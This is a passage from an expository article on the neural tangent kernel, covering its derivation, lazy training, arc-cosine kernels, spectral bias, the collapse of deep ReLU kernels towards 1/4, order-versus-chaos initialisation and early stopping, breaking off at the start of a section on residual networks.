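# The neural tangent kernel for deep, recurrent and residual networks, and what it leaves unexplained about depth

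## What is the neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity between two inputs to a neural network. Two inputs are similar if small changes to the network's weights would change the outputs for both in the same way. In a very wide network, the NTK hardly changes during training, so training amounts to kernel regression, an old and well-understood statistical method, with the NTK as the kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It is appealing partly because it gives a formula for the result of training a wide network with any number of layers.

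### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a number. The weights θ are the adjustable numbers inside the network, which are arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. Every layer except the last is a hidden layer, which also applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each sum. A common activation is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its activation. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so a network with L = 2 has one hidden layer.

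Training begins from random weights θ₀, typically independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. Suppose there are N training examples x₁, …, x_N with correct answers y₁, …, y_N. The squared loss, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², measures how far the network is from those answers. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With very small steps the process becomes a differential equation:

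dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, a list with one entry per weight.

The loss is a complicated function of the weights, and nobody can solve this equation in general. But the loss is a simple, bowl-shaped function of the N outputs. The whole theory is therefore based on following the outputs instead of the weights.

### From weights to outputs

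The chain rule does the work. The output at any input x changes at the rate ⟨∇f(x; θ), dθ/dt⟩, where the angle brackets denote an inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Substituting the equation above gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩

The tangent kernel K(x, xᵢ) determines how strongly an error at the training example xᵢ changes the prediction at x. The equation is exact at any width. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives it in three lines and then explains that it is awkward to use because K involves a sum over all the weights, depends on the random draw of θ₀, and changes during training. For a network of finite width, K is called the empirical tangent kernel.

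Most of these troubles disappear if the network stays close to its linearisation, that is, to its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩

The right-hand side is linear in the weights. It isn't linear in x, since ∇f(x; θ₀) can be a very irregular function of the input. But the gradient no longer depends on where training has got to, and K stays frozen at its initial value. Write u for the list of outputs on the training examples, y for the list of correct answers, and H for the N × N table of values K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Arora, Du and colleagues, in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, set out the result in its cleanest form:

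du/dt = −H (u − y), and so u(t) − y = e^(−Ht) (u(0) − y)

If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, the training error shrinks exponentially to zero. The prediction at a new input follows by integrating the same equation. When the initial outputs are zero, it ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ y

where k(x) is the list of similarities K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_N). (If the initial outputs aren't zero, the formula applies to the differences y − u(0), and the initial output f(x; θ₀) stays on as an added term.) This is the kernel-regression predictor. A kernel, in general, is a symmetric function of two inputs for which a table like H never has negative eigenvalues. Any inner product of feature vectors qualifies, and the feature vector of x is here the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀). The predictor adds up similarities to the training examples, with coefficients that make it pass exactly through every yᵢ. The weights have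 dropped out altogether. What remains is the inversion of an N × N matrix.

### Why the weights of a wide network barely move

All of this depends on the linearisation being accurate, and it isn't obvious why it should be. Training has to change the outputs by a normal amount, which seems to require moving the weights far from their initial values.

Consider one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

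with the entries of vⱼ and wⱼ of order 1 at the start. The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at a sensible size, because a sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows only like √n. Now let each vⱼ move by a small amount δ. One such move shifts the output by about δ/√n. But gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that helps, so the n shifts don't cancel as the random terms did. They add up to n × δ/√n = √n δ. To move the output by an amount of order 1, then, δ has to be only about 1/√n. At a width of 10,000 that is one per cent of a typical weight. The terms that the linearisation leaves out are of order δ²/√n per neuron, which comes to about 1/√n over all of them, so the error vanishes as the network widens.

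There are n² weights between two hidden layers. Each has an influence of about 1/n on the output, and by the same reasoning each needs to move only about 1/n. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured both rates in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers (L = 4) on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, at a range of widths. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between them.

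Jacot and colleagues formalized the idea in two theorems. They first proved that, at the start of training, the kernel tends to a fixed function as the hidden layers widen without limit. This function is the same for every random draw of the weights because the kernel is in effect an average over neurons, so the law of large numbers applies. It depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. They then proved that the kernel stays at this limit throughout training. From here on, "the NTK" means the limiting kernel.

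The second theorem relies on three facts that depend on one another. The kernel is stable because the weights stay near their starting point, the weights stay there because the error shrinks before they can move far, and the error shrinks because the kernel is stable. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains how proofs of this kind avoid circular reasoning. They assume that the kernel is stable up to some time and deduce a bound on how far the weights have moved by then. If the network is wide enough, this bound is tighter than the assumption needed, so the stable period can't end there, and it extends to the whole of training. Zhao also points out that the training error vanishes even if the kernel changes, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero.

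Jacot and colleagues took the widths to infinity one layer after another, and for their second theorem they assumed a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. Arora and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks of finite width. If the initial output is scaled down to near zero and the width exceeds a certain polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of H's smallest eigenvalue, then at any given test input the trained network will very probably agree with kernel regression to within a chosen tolerance. The widths required by such proofs tend to be enormous, so experiments are needed to test the approximation at practical widths. In one experiment by Jacot and colleagues, with L = 4, the kernel of a network of width 500 visibly grew over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between real networks and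 their linearisations at practical sizes, including for one type of image classifier in common use. But Arora and colleagues found that, even on the simple task of distinguishing photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of cars, linearising a network of practical size could lower accuracy by five percentage points compared with the exact infinite-width kernel.

Width may not be the real reason a network trains like its linearisation. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued that the scale of the output is responsible. If a smooth model's output is zero at the start and is multiplied by a large number s, the weights have to move only about 1/s to change the output by a normal amount. Curvature then contributes about s × (1/s)², or 1/s, to that change, which becomes negligible as s grows. They proved that over any fixed stretch of training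 the scaled model and its linearisation stay within order 1/s of each other, and their proof doesn't require a wide model, or even a neural network. They called this behaviour lazy training, also known as the kernel regime.

On this account, wide networks are lazy because of the factor in front of the sum. With one hidden layer of width n and a factor c(n), the network becomes lazy if n × c(n) grows without bound. The usual 1/√n satisfies this, since the product is √n. A factor of 1/n doesn't, because the product stays at 1. Each weight then has to move by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is, and the linearisation fails. So infinite width leads to the kernel regime only with a suitable scaling. Chizat and colleagues doubted that this scaling was a good choice. When they pushed convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, into the lazy regime, accuracy dropped.

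### The kernel of one hidden layer

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer the NTK has a closed form, short enough to work out by hand. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, write it in terms of two functions of u = x·x′, the cosine of the angle between two inputs of length 1:

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u) / π

κ₁(u) = [u (π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

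These are the arc-cosine functions. A ReLU neuron is active on an input x if wⱼ·x is positive. For a neuron with random Gaussian weights, κ₀ is twice the probability that it is active on both of two inputs, and κ₁ is twice the average product of its outputs on them. The doubling comes from using the factor √(2/n) instead of √(1/n), which makes κ₀(1) = κ₁(1) = 1.

The gradient of the network has two parts. With respect to an output weight vⱼ it is √(2/n) σ(wⱼ·x), and the inner products of these entries average out to κ₁(u). With respect to the hidden weights wⱼ it is √(2/n) vⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) x, where σ′ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Those inner products average out to u κ₀(u), with the extra u coming from x·x′. The NTK is the sum:

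K(x, x′) = u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)

When two inputs are 60 degrees apart, u = 0.5. A random neuron is active on both with probability one third, and κ₀ is twice that probability, about 0.667. The other function, κ₁, is about 0.609. The kernel is therefore 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.609 ≈ 0.942, compared with 2 for identical inputs.

| Angle between inputs | κ₀ | κ₁ | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
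| 90° | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an infinitely wide network starts with zero output and trains on a single example with the answer 1. After training, the predictor with these values gives 0.942/2 ≈ 0.47 at an input 60 degrees from the training input, 0.16 at a right angle to it, and 0 at the opposite point.

The two terms of the sum also show how the tangent kernel differs from the random-feature kernel. If gradient descent trains only the output weights and leaves the hidden layer at its random values, the kernel is κ₁ alone. This is the random-feature kernel, also called the conjugate kernel or the NNGP (neural network Gaussian process) kernel. The last name refers to the fact that, over random draws of the weights, the outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian distribution, whose covariance is this kernel. When only the output weights are trained,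 the linearisation is exact at any width, because the network is linear in those weights. The tangent kernel adds the term u κ₀(u), which is the contribution of the hidden weights. Jacot and colleagues interpret this term as learning by the lower layers, because each neuron's activity hardly changes but the changes together have a real effect on the output. Halverson objects that the network does not learn features in this limit. The dispute depends on what one means by a fixed feature.

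### Slow waves are cheap, fast waves are dear

Knowing the kernel, one can ask which functions a network in this regime learns easily. The simplest place to look is a circle. Let the inputs be points spread evenly around it, and let the target be some function of the angle. The NTK depends only on the angle between two points, so it treats every position on the circle alike. It follows that its eigenfunctions are the sine and cosine waves of frequency k = 0, 1, 2, and so on: average such a wave against the kernel and the same wave comes back, multiplied by a number μₖ, its eigenvalue. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated these numbers for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, training the hidden weights only. For even frequencies from 2 upwards,

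μₖ = 2(k² + 1) / [π² (k² − 1)²]

which for large k shrinks like 1/k². This shrinkage is the kernel's eigenvalue decay.

During training, the error along each wave decays independently at a rate proportional to μₖ. A wave of frequency k therefore takes time proportional to k² to learn, so a network learns the low-frequency waves in a target long before the high-frequency ones. This is called spectral bias. Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of two waves, of frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 to fit both. That gap is far larger than the factor of about 15 in the formula, so the example illustrates the order of learning better than the speed. They measured the speed by timing single waves separately. The time to reach a 5 per cent error grew as k to the power 1.94 in networks with one and five hidden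 layers, and to the power 2.11 in a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it). The two deeper networks had a width of 256, far from the infinite-width limit.

The same eigenvalues μₖ determine a function's norm. If the function is a sum of waves with amplitudes aₖ, its squared norm is Σₖ aₖ²/μₖ. The functions for which this sum is finite form the kernel's function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). When μₖ is close to 1/k², a wave of frequency 20 has about a hundred times the squared norm of a wave of frequency 2 with the same amplitude. The kernel-regression predictor has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the training data, so it fills gaps in the data with low-frequency waves where the training points allow it.

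A network may be unable to learn some functions at all. Basri and colleagues analysed a network whose neurons had no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) and found that the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upwards are exactly zero. When they trained such a network, with 2,000 hidden neurons, on 51 points from a wave of frequency 3, it passed through every point, but only by combining even frequencies, and it was badly wrong between the points. Adding biases makes the eigenvalues of these odd frequencies nonzero, with a similar decay.

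The eigenvalues of the two kernels from the previous section also decay at different rates. Results that Bietti and Bach collect imply that on the circle, with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues at frequency k fall like 1/k⁴ for the random-feature kernel and like 1/k² for the tangent kernel. Training the hidden weights as well as the output weights therefore makes high-frequency waves much easier to learn.

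Waves on a circle are a special case. On a higher-dimensional sphere, their counterparts are the spherical harmonics, and for real data one has to compute the eigenfunctions numerically. Jacot and colleagues did this for 512 handwritten digits. The largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a nearly constant function, and the next was 0.00108. A wide network would therefore fit the average level of its output about forty times faster than it learned the first real distinction among the digits.

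The NTK extends from one hidden layer to any number, by a recursion that builds each layer's kernel from the one below. For a network of depth 10, computations in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) show the same waves on the circle, with eigenvalues that again fall steadily as the frequency rises.

Deep networks have outperformed shallow ones in practice, but there is still no firm prediction of how deep a network should be for a given dataset (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). Does the tangent kernel, which describes training at any depth, explain why the extra layers help?

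## How does the kernel extend to deep feed-forward networks, and what happens at great depth?

The NTK of a deep network comes from repeating the calculation for one hidden layer once per layer. A forward pass computes how similar two inputs are after each hidden layer. A backward pass computes how similarly the output depends on each layer for the two inputs. The kernel is the product of these two results at each layer, summed over all layers.

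### The forward pass

Take an input x of length 1, write g₀ = x, and let the hidden layers compute

g_ℓ = √(2/n) σ(W_ℓ g_(ℓ−1)), for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

Here g_ℓ is the vector of neuron activities in layer ℓ, W_ℓ is that layer's weight matrix, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and σ is ReLU. The last layer outputs f = W_L g_(L−1).

If u is the cosine of the angle between the first input and a second input x′, the inner product of their lists of activities after a very wide first layer is κ₁(u), as in a network with one hidden layer.

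The second hidden layer is in the same position, except that the lists it receives have cosine κ₁(u) instead of u. So the same function applies again, and again at every layer above. Write κ^ℓ for the similarity of the two lists that enter layer ℓ. Then

κ^1 = u, and κ^ℓ = κ₁(κ^(ℓ−1))

The superscript is the layer number, and the subscripts of κ₀ and κ₁ name the two arc-cosine functions. Because κ₁(1) = 1, the lists keep length 1 at every layer. The last of these similarities, κ^L, is the random-feature kernel of a network of depth L.

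Each random ReLU layer pulls different inputs closer together, because κ₁(u) is larger than u for every u below 1. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the similarities entering the first four layers are 0.5, 0.609, 0.684 and 0.738. The corresponding angles are 60, 52, 47 and 42 degrees, and by the tenth layer the angle is down to 28 degrees.

### The backward pass

The gradient of the output with respect to a weight in layer ℓ is the activity of the neuron below the weight times the sensitivity of the output to the weighted sum at the neuron above. The inner product of the gradients at inputs x and x′, taken over all the weights in the layer, is therefore κ^ℓ times B^ℓ, where κ^ℓ is the inner product of the activities at the two inputs and B^ℓ is the inner product of the sensitivities.

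At the output there is nothing further to pass through, so B^L = 1. To go down one layer, the chain rule multiplies the list of sensitivities by the transposed weights and sets the entries of inactive neurons to zero. Random Gaussian weights preserve the inner product on average. The zeros leave only the neurons that are active on both inputs, and twice the share of such neurons is κ₀(κ^ℓ). Hence

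B^ℓ = κ₀(κ^ℓ) B^(ℓ+1)

Adding up the layers gives the NTK:

K_L = Σ_ℓ κ^ℓ × κ₀(κ^ℓ) κ₀(κ^(ℓ+1)) ⋯ κ₀(κ^(L−1))

The sum runs from ℓ = 1 to L, and the last term is just κ^L. Bietti and Bach write the same thing as a recursion, which is easier to compute:

K_L = κ₀(κ^(L−1)) K_(L−1) + κ^L, starting from K₁ = u

Adding a layer thus multiplies the old kernel by a number between 0 and 1 and adds the new random-feature kernel.

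At 60 degrees and L = 3, the first layer contributes 0.5 × 0.667 × 0.708 ≈ 0.236, the second 0.609 × 0.708 ≈ 0.431, and the third 0.684, for a total of 1.351. For identical inputs every factor is 1, so K_L = L, which is 3 here. Dividing by L makes different depths comparable, and 1.351/3 is about 0.450. The same recursion gives the following normalised values for other angles and depths.

| Depth L | 0° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
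|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.471 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.229 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.434 | 0.265 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.379 | 0.316 | 0.283 |

The values in the 60-degree column fall slowly with depth, but the more important change is that the values within each row get closer together. At L = 2, the kernel is 0.47 for an input at 60 degrees and 0 for an opposite input. By L = 10, this gap has shrunk to about 0.1.

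### Weights that appear twice

The backward-pass calculation has a gap because it averages over a layer's weights as though they were freshly drawn at random, even though the forward pass has already used them. Those weights affect which neurons are active in the layers above, and therefore how sensitive the output is to those neurons. Theorists had long ignored this dependence because the results agreed with simulations, and they called the simplification the gradient independence assumption.

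*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a simple condition under which the weights in the backward pass can be treated as independent of those in the forward pass. The output weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other weights, and appear nowhere else in the network. A weight matrix and its transpose can then interact only along paths that run through the output weights. Each of these paths contains an unpaired output weight, so its average is zero.

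Without the condition, the calculation can give the wrong result. Yang's counterexample is a network with two hidden layers whose second activation squares its input and whose output is the plain average of the last layer's activities. For an input that makes every neuron in the first layer equal to 1, the independence assumption implies that the sensitivities of that layer average zero, but their true average is 2. If the output uses random weights with mean zero instead of the plain average, the true average is zero.

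The standard networks of the previous section meet the condition, as do most others. Yang proved that the tangent kernel at the start of training has a fixed limit for any architecture built from matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions applied neuron by neuron. Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers all qualify. Yang's proof widens all the layers together, whereas Jacot and colleagues had to widen them one after another. In simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192, the kernels of several architectures approached the limits Yang had computed.

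This result concerns only the random starting point. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) extended it to training by showing that, for the same class of architectures, the outputs follow kernel gradient descent with the limiting kernel. Here the assumption that the weights W and their transpose Wᵀ are independent fails after a single step. Gradient descent changes the activities of a lower layer by an amount that involves Wᵀ, and the next forward pass multiplies that change by W. For a vector v, the product W Wᵀ v (with W scaled by 1/√n) is random noise plus v, because the squares of the weights don't cancel. The v term carries the lower layers' learning to the output, and treating W and Wᵀ as independent would remove it.

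Yang and Littwin hold the depth, the data and the training time fixed while the width grows. Their theorem therefore proves that the limit exists but does not give a width at which a real network comes close to it.

### How wide is wide enough?

According to Arora and colleagues, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, Zou and colleagues, and others had shown that gradient descent brings the training error of a deep network of finite width to zero if the width greatly exceeds the number of training examples. These proofs, too, rely on the weights staying close to their starting point. They guarantee that the network fits the training data but don't establish what it predicts on other inputs.

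For the kernel itself, Arora and colleagues give an explicit width. Counting hidden layers only (so their L is one less than the depth here), they prove that at the start of training the empirical kernel of a ReLU network is within ε of the NTK, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every hidden layer has a width of at least a constant times

(L¹⁴/ε⁴) log(L/δ)

With three hidden layers and a tolerance of 0.1, the first factor alone is about 48 billion neurons per layer. Doubling the number of hidden layers multiplies this factor by 16,384. For comparison, Jacot and colleagues saw the kernel settle at widths between 500 and 10,000.

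The exponent of L differs between statements of the theorem. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, quote it with L⁶ in place of L¹⁴ and an error of Lε in place of ε, which amounts to L¹⁰ at a fixed error. They also quote a much milder bound for the forward pass alone, which requires a width of order L²/ε², or 900 in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

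Much of the difference comes from the kink in ReLU. The slope of κ₀ becomes infinite at u = 1, so an error of ε² in the similarity of two lists can become an error of order ε in κ₀. The forward pass must therefore be accurate to ε² for the backward pass to be accurate to ε, which raises the requirement from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴.

The theorems for trained networks are vaguer. Arora and colleagues prove that a trained ReLU network agrees with kernel regression if its width exceeds a certain polynomial, but they don't state the polynomial's exponents. The corresponding theorem of Lee and colleagues describes the limit as the width tends to infinity and gives no sufficient width for a given depth and dataset. So nobody can use these results to certify that a particular deep network behaves like its kernel. The evidence that networks of practical width sometimes do so comes from experiments, mostly at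 modest depth.

### Why every pair of inputs ends at one quarter

The table above suggests that the kernel's values at different nonzero angles converge as depth grows. When the depth goes to infinity after the width, they all tend to exactly 1/4, while the value for identical inputs stays at 1.

To see why, let e be the amount by which the similarity κ^ℓ falls short of 1. Bietti and Bach give the expansions of the two arc-cosine functions near 1:

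κ₁(1 − e) ≈ 1 − e + (2√2/3π) e^(3/2)

κ₀(1 − e) ≈ 1 − (√2/π) √e

According to the first, each layer reduces the shortfall by about 0.3 × e^(3/2). This is a slow decline that gets slower as e shrinks. The quantity 1/√e rises by nearly the same amount, √2/(3π) ≈ 0.15, at every layer, so after many layers it is about 0.15ℓ. Put this into the second expansion and everything cancels except a 3:

κ₀(κ^ℓ) ≈ 1 − 3/ℓ

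Layer ℓ's contribution to the kernel contains all such factors from ℓ up to the top, and their product is about (ℓ/L)³. A layer halfway up therefore contributes only an eighth of what it would for identical inputs, and a layer a tenth of the way up contributes a thousandth. The forward similarities are close to 1 for most layers of a very deep network, so the kernel is roughly the sum of (ℓ/L)³ over all layers, which is about L/4. Dividing by L leaves 1/4 for any nonzero angle between the inputs.

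The number depends on the activation. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) obtains 1/3 for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, at the corresponding initialisation. A smooth activation gives factors of 1 − 2/ℓ, whose products behave like (ℓ/L)² and sum to about L/3.

Huang and colleagues proved the limit for ReLU. They leave the output layer untrained, which changes the values at finite depth but not the limit. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, found the exact rate. The distance from the limit shrinks like log(L)/L, uniformly over all pairs of inputs at least some fixed angle apart. This is slow enough that at L = 10 the value for inputs 60 degrees apart is still 0.379.

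### A regression that memorises and learns nothing

A kernel with only two values makes kernel regression simple enough to do by hand. Suppose there are N distinct training inputs and the labels are centred, meaning that they add up to zero. The table H has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else. So

H = ¾ I + ¼ J

where I is the identity and J is the table filled with ones. Multiplying J by the labels y gives zero, because they add up to zero. Hence Hy = ¾y, and the regression coefficients are H⁻¹y = (4/3)y.

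At a training input x_j, the prediction is 4/3 times the sum of y_j and a quarter of all the other labels. If the labels are centred, the other labels add up to −y_j, so the prediction is (4/3)(y_j − ¼y_j) = y_j, a perfect fit. At any new input, all N similarities are 1/4, so the prediction is (4/3) × ¼ × (the sum of the labels) = 0, whether the input is almost the same as a training input or its opposite. If the labels aren't centred, the prediction is still the same for every new input, at N/(N + 3) times the average label.

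Hayou and colleagues proved that, for inputs on a sphere, every eigenvalue of the normalised kernel tends to zero with depth except the one for constant functions. The eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity, sum to the kernel's diagonal value of 1, and in the limit three quarters of that total is spread over infinitely many non-constant eigenfunctions, each with a vanishing share. A predictor built from these eigenfunctions can put a spike on each training point but do little else. This applies only in the infinite-depth limit; at every finite depth, the kernel can still represent essentially the same functions as a shallow one.

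Huang and colleagues tested how much the collapse matters for real images. They used kernel regression with the exact NTK, at depths up to 2,000, to distinguish handwritten zeros from eights and photographs of aeroplanes from ships. The training error was always zero, with either 200 or 2,000 training images and over 20 random selections. Test accuracy fell markedly as depth increased, and with 200 training images it was no better than guessing at depths of 1,000 and above.

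As depth increases, the prediction shrinks towards zero, but accuracy survives for a while because a classifier uses only the prediction's sign, which may still be right. The limit alone doesn't determine the depth at which classification fails.

### Order, chaos and the line between them

The 1/4 limit depends on the choice of initial weights. Xiao and colleagues study other choices using χ, the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. It equals the variance scale of the weights (the variance of one weight times the width) multiplied by the average squared slope of the activation. A ReLU's slope is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average squared slope is 1/2. The usual initialisation has a variance scale of 2 and therefore gives χ = 1. All the formulas above use this initialisation, with the 2 appearing under the square root.

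In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, small differences between inputs shrink until all inputs have the same activities. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, small differences grow, and even similar inputs become less alike until they reach a fixed correlation below 1. The boundary, χ = 1, is called the critical line, or the edge of chaos.

The network fails differently in each case. Xiao and colleagues measure how hard a network is to train by the condition number of H, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The largest eigenvalue limits how big a step gradient descent can take without diverging, and the smallest determines how many such steps it takes to reduce the part of the error that shrinks most slowly. They measure generalisation by what happens to the prediction on new inputs when the labels are centred.

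| | Ordered (χ < 1) | Critical (χ = 1) | Chaotic (χ > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of H at great depth | all equal | diagonal and off-diagonal entries grow in a fixed ratio | diagonal entries dominate |
| Condition number | grows exponentially | tends to (N + 3)/3 for ReLU, (N + 2)/2 for tanh | tends to 1 |
| Prediction on new inputs | tends to a limit that depends on the data | shrinks like 1/L | shrinks exponentially |

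A Gaussian kernel, which assigns high similarity to points within a certain distance of each other, shows the same two extremes. If that distance is very large, all points look alike, and the regression depends on tiny differences in H. If it is very small, each point is similar only to itself, so H is close to the identity and easy to invert, but the training data don't affect predictions at any other point.

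In the ordered phase, a very deep network could generalise, but training it is impractical because the time needed grows exponentially with depth. The depth scale for this growth is about −1/log χ, which is less than ten layers when χ = 0.9. In the chaotic phase, the network trains easily but does not generalise. On the critical line, the condition number stays finite and the prediction decays only as 1/L. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this slow decay is why critically initialised networks with thousands of layers have been able to generalise.

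They tested the theory on finite convolutional networks, training them on 1,000 photographs from ten categories across a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only around 10 per cent test accuracy, which is chance. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth increased, roughly where the theory predicted.

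Hayou and colleagues give matching rates. The kernel's entries for different inputs approach their limit exponentially fast in both the ordered and the chaotic phase, and at a rate of log(L)/L on the edge of chaos. They conclude that kernel training becomes impossible in both phases, because H approaches a constant table that has no inverse. For the chaotic phase this contradicts Xiao and colleagues, who seem to be right. The theorem of Hayou and colleagues covers only pairs of different inputs. It leaves out the diagonal entries, which grow exponentially in the chaotic phase and make H very easy to invert. Their experiments away from the edge of chaos used the ordered phase, so they did not test the chaotic one.

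Those experiments are still the most direct comparison between deep kernels and deep networks. Hayou and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. They computed the kernel's predictions from 10,000 images and also trained networks by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The table gives test accuracy for fully connected ReLU networks.

| Depth | Kernel, edge of chaos | Network, edge of chaos | Kernel, ordered | Network, ordered |
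|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 97.6% | chance | chance |
| 300 | chance | 98.1% | chance | chance |

At depth 30, whether the kernel and the trained network work depends on the initialisation, so the theory of phases describes a property that real networks share with their kernels. At depth 300, the kernel fails even on the edge of chaos, while the trained network does slightly better than it did at depth 30. Tanh networks and convolutional networks showed the same pattern.

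The infinite-width NTK of depth 300 therefore doesn't describe the real network of the same depth, and can't explain why it works. One possible reason is that the network's weights and features move further than the theory allows. Another is that the theory takes the width to infinity first, whereas the depth of the real network may be a sizeable fraction of its width, in which case the kernel at the start of training is random. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

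### Can the right depth and stopping time prevent the collapse?

The collapse result assumes a fixed dataset, unlimited depth and training that runs to the end. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) objects that these conditions don't match practice, where depth is usually small compared with the number of examples and training often stops early. The paper asks what happens if depth and stopping time both depend on the size of the dataset.

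Stopping training early limits the effect of small eigenvalues on the regression. After training for a time t, the regression multiplies an error component with eigenvalue λ by (1 − e^(−λt))/λ instead of 1/λ. When λt is small, this factor is about t, so a tiny eigenvalue can no longer make the prediction extremely large. This matters at a fixed depth, where adding training points to a sphere eventually puts some very close together and drives the smallest eigenvalue of H towards zero.

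Their theorem applies to infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks trained on the squared loss, with distinct inputs on a sphere. The depth may increase, but much more slowly than the width. Unlike earlier results on early stopping, the theorem doesn't require the data to come from a smooth probability distribution. It distinguishes two situations:

- If the training inputs stay at least some fixed angle apart as their number N grows, the eigenvectors of H come within order 1/L of those of the limiting table ¾I + ¼J, and the difference between the actual predictor and the collapsed one is at most of order N.
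- If some inputs come arbitrarily close together, stopping at a time much shorter than the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue keeps the norm of the operator that turns labels into predictions within order N.

In both situations the predictor still distinguishes between new inputs if the depth is at most of order 1/√(1 − κ₁(u)), where u is the cosine of the angle between two of the training inputs. The closest pair gives the highest limit. The expression is about 8 for a pair 10 degrees apart and about 81 for a pair 1 degree apart, and the depth limit is that number times a constant not given in the theorem.

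The kernel avoids collapse mainly because this cap keeps the network too shallow for it to collapse at the distances that matter. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the cap is very low. In an example with about a billion random points in 128 dimensions, St-Arnaud and colleagues find that the expression is no more than about 1.37, with a probability of at least 96 per cent. The scaling they propose for such data grows like N^(1/127), so doubling the permitted depth would take about 10³⁸ times as many examples. Real images cluster much more closely than random points, which would allow greater depths.

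St-Arnaud and colleagues' theorem states that the kernel converges to 1/4 at a rate of 1/L, but Hayou and colleagues prove a rate of log(L)/L. The derivation of the faster rate drops corrections of order 1/ℓ at each layer, which add up to the missing logarithm. St-Arnaud and colleagues also place their kernel in the ordered phase because their weights have a variance scale of 1. But they then multiply the kernel by a factor that undoes the resulting shrinkage, and for ReLU networks without biases this turns it into the critical kernel discussed above. Neither point affects the limit of 1/4.

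The theorem shows that a suitably limited deep kernel gives stable predictions that vary with the input, but not that those predictions are good or better than a shallow kernel's. The experiments on depth, which use random points and handwritten digits at depths up to 30, track convergence rates, eigenvalues and the size of the predictor, but don't compare test accuracy between depths. The smallest eigenvalue of H does improve with depth, rising until it stabilises, which takes a depth of only about 5 for large datasets. But it rises because H is approaching ¾I + ¼J, a matrix that fits every training point but gives no useful predictions anywhere else. Suitably scaled skip connections avoid that limit without a cap on depth.

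## What do skip connections change?

A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers and adds it to their output. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced networks with this design, called residual networks or ResNets, in 2016. They trained image classifiers with 152 layers, and later about 1,000, at a time when few people used plain feed-forward networks with more than 30. The tangent kernel of a residual network, called the residual kernel, differs from that of a plain network. If the network scales its blocks down enough, this kernel doesn't collapse at great depth, but it ends up close to the kernel of a shallow network.

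### A sum of shallow kernels

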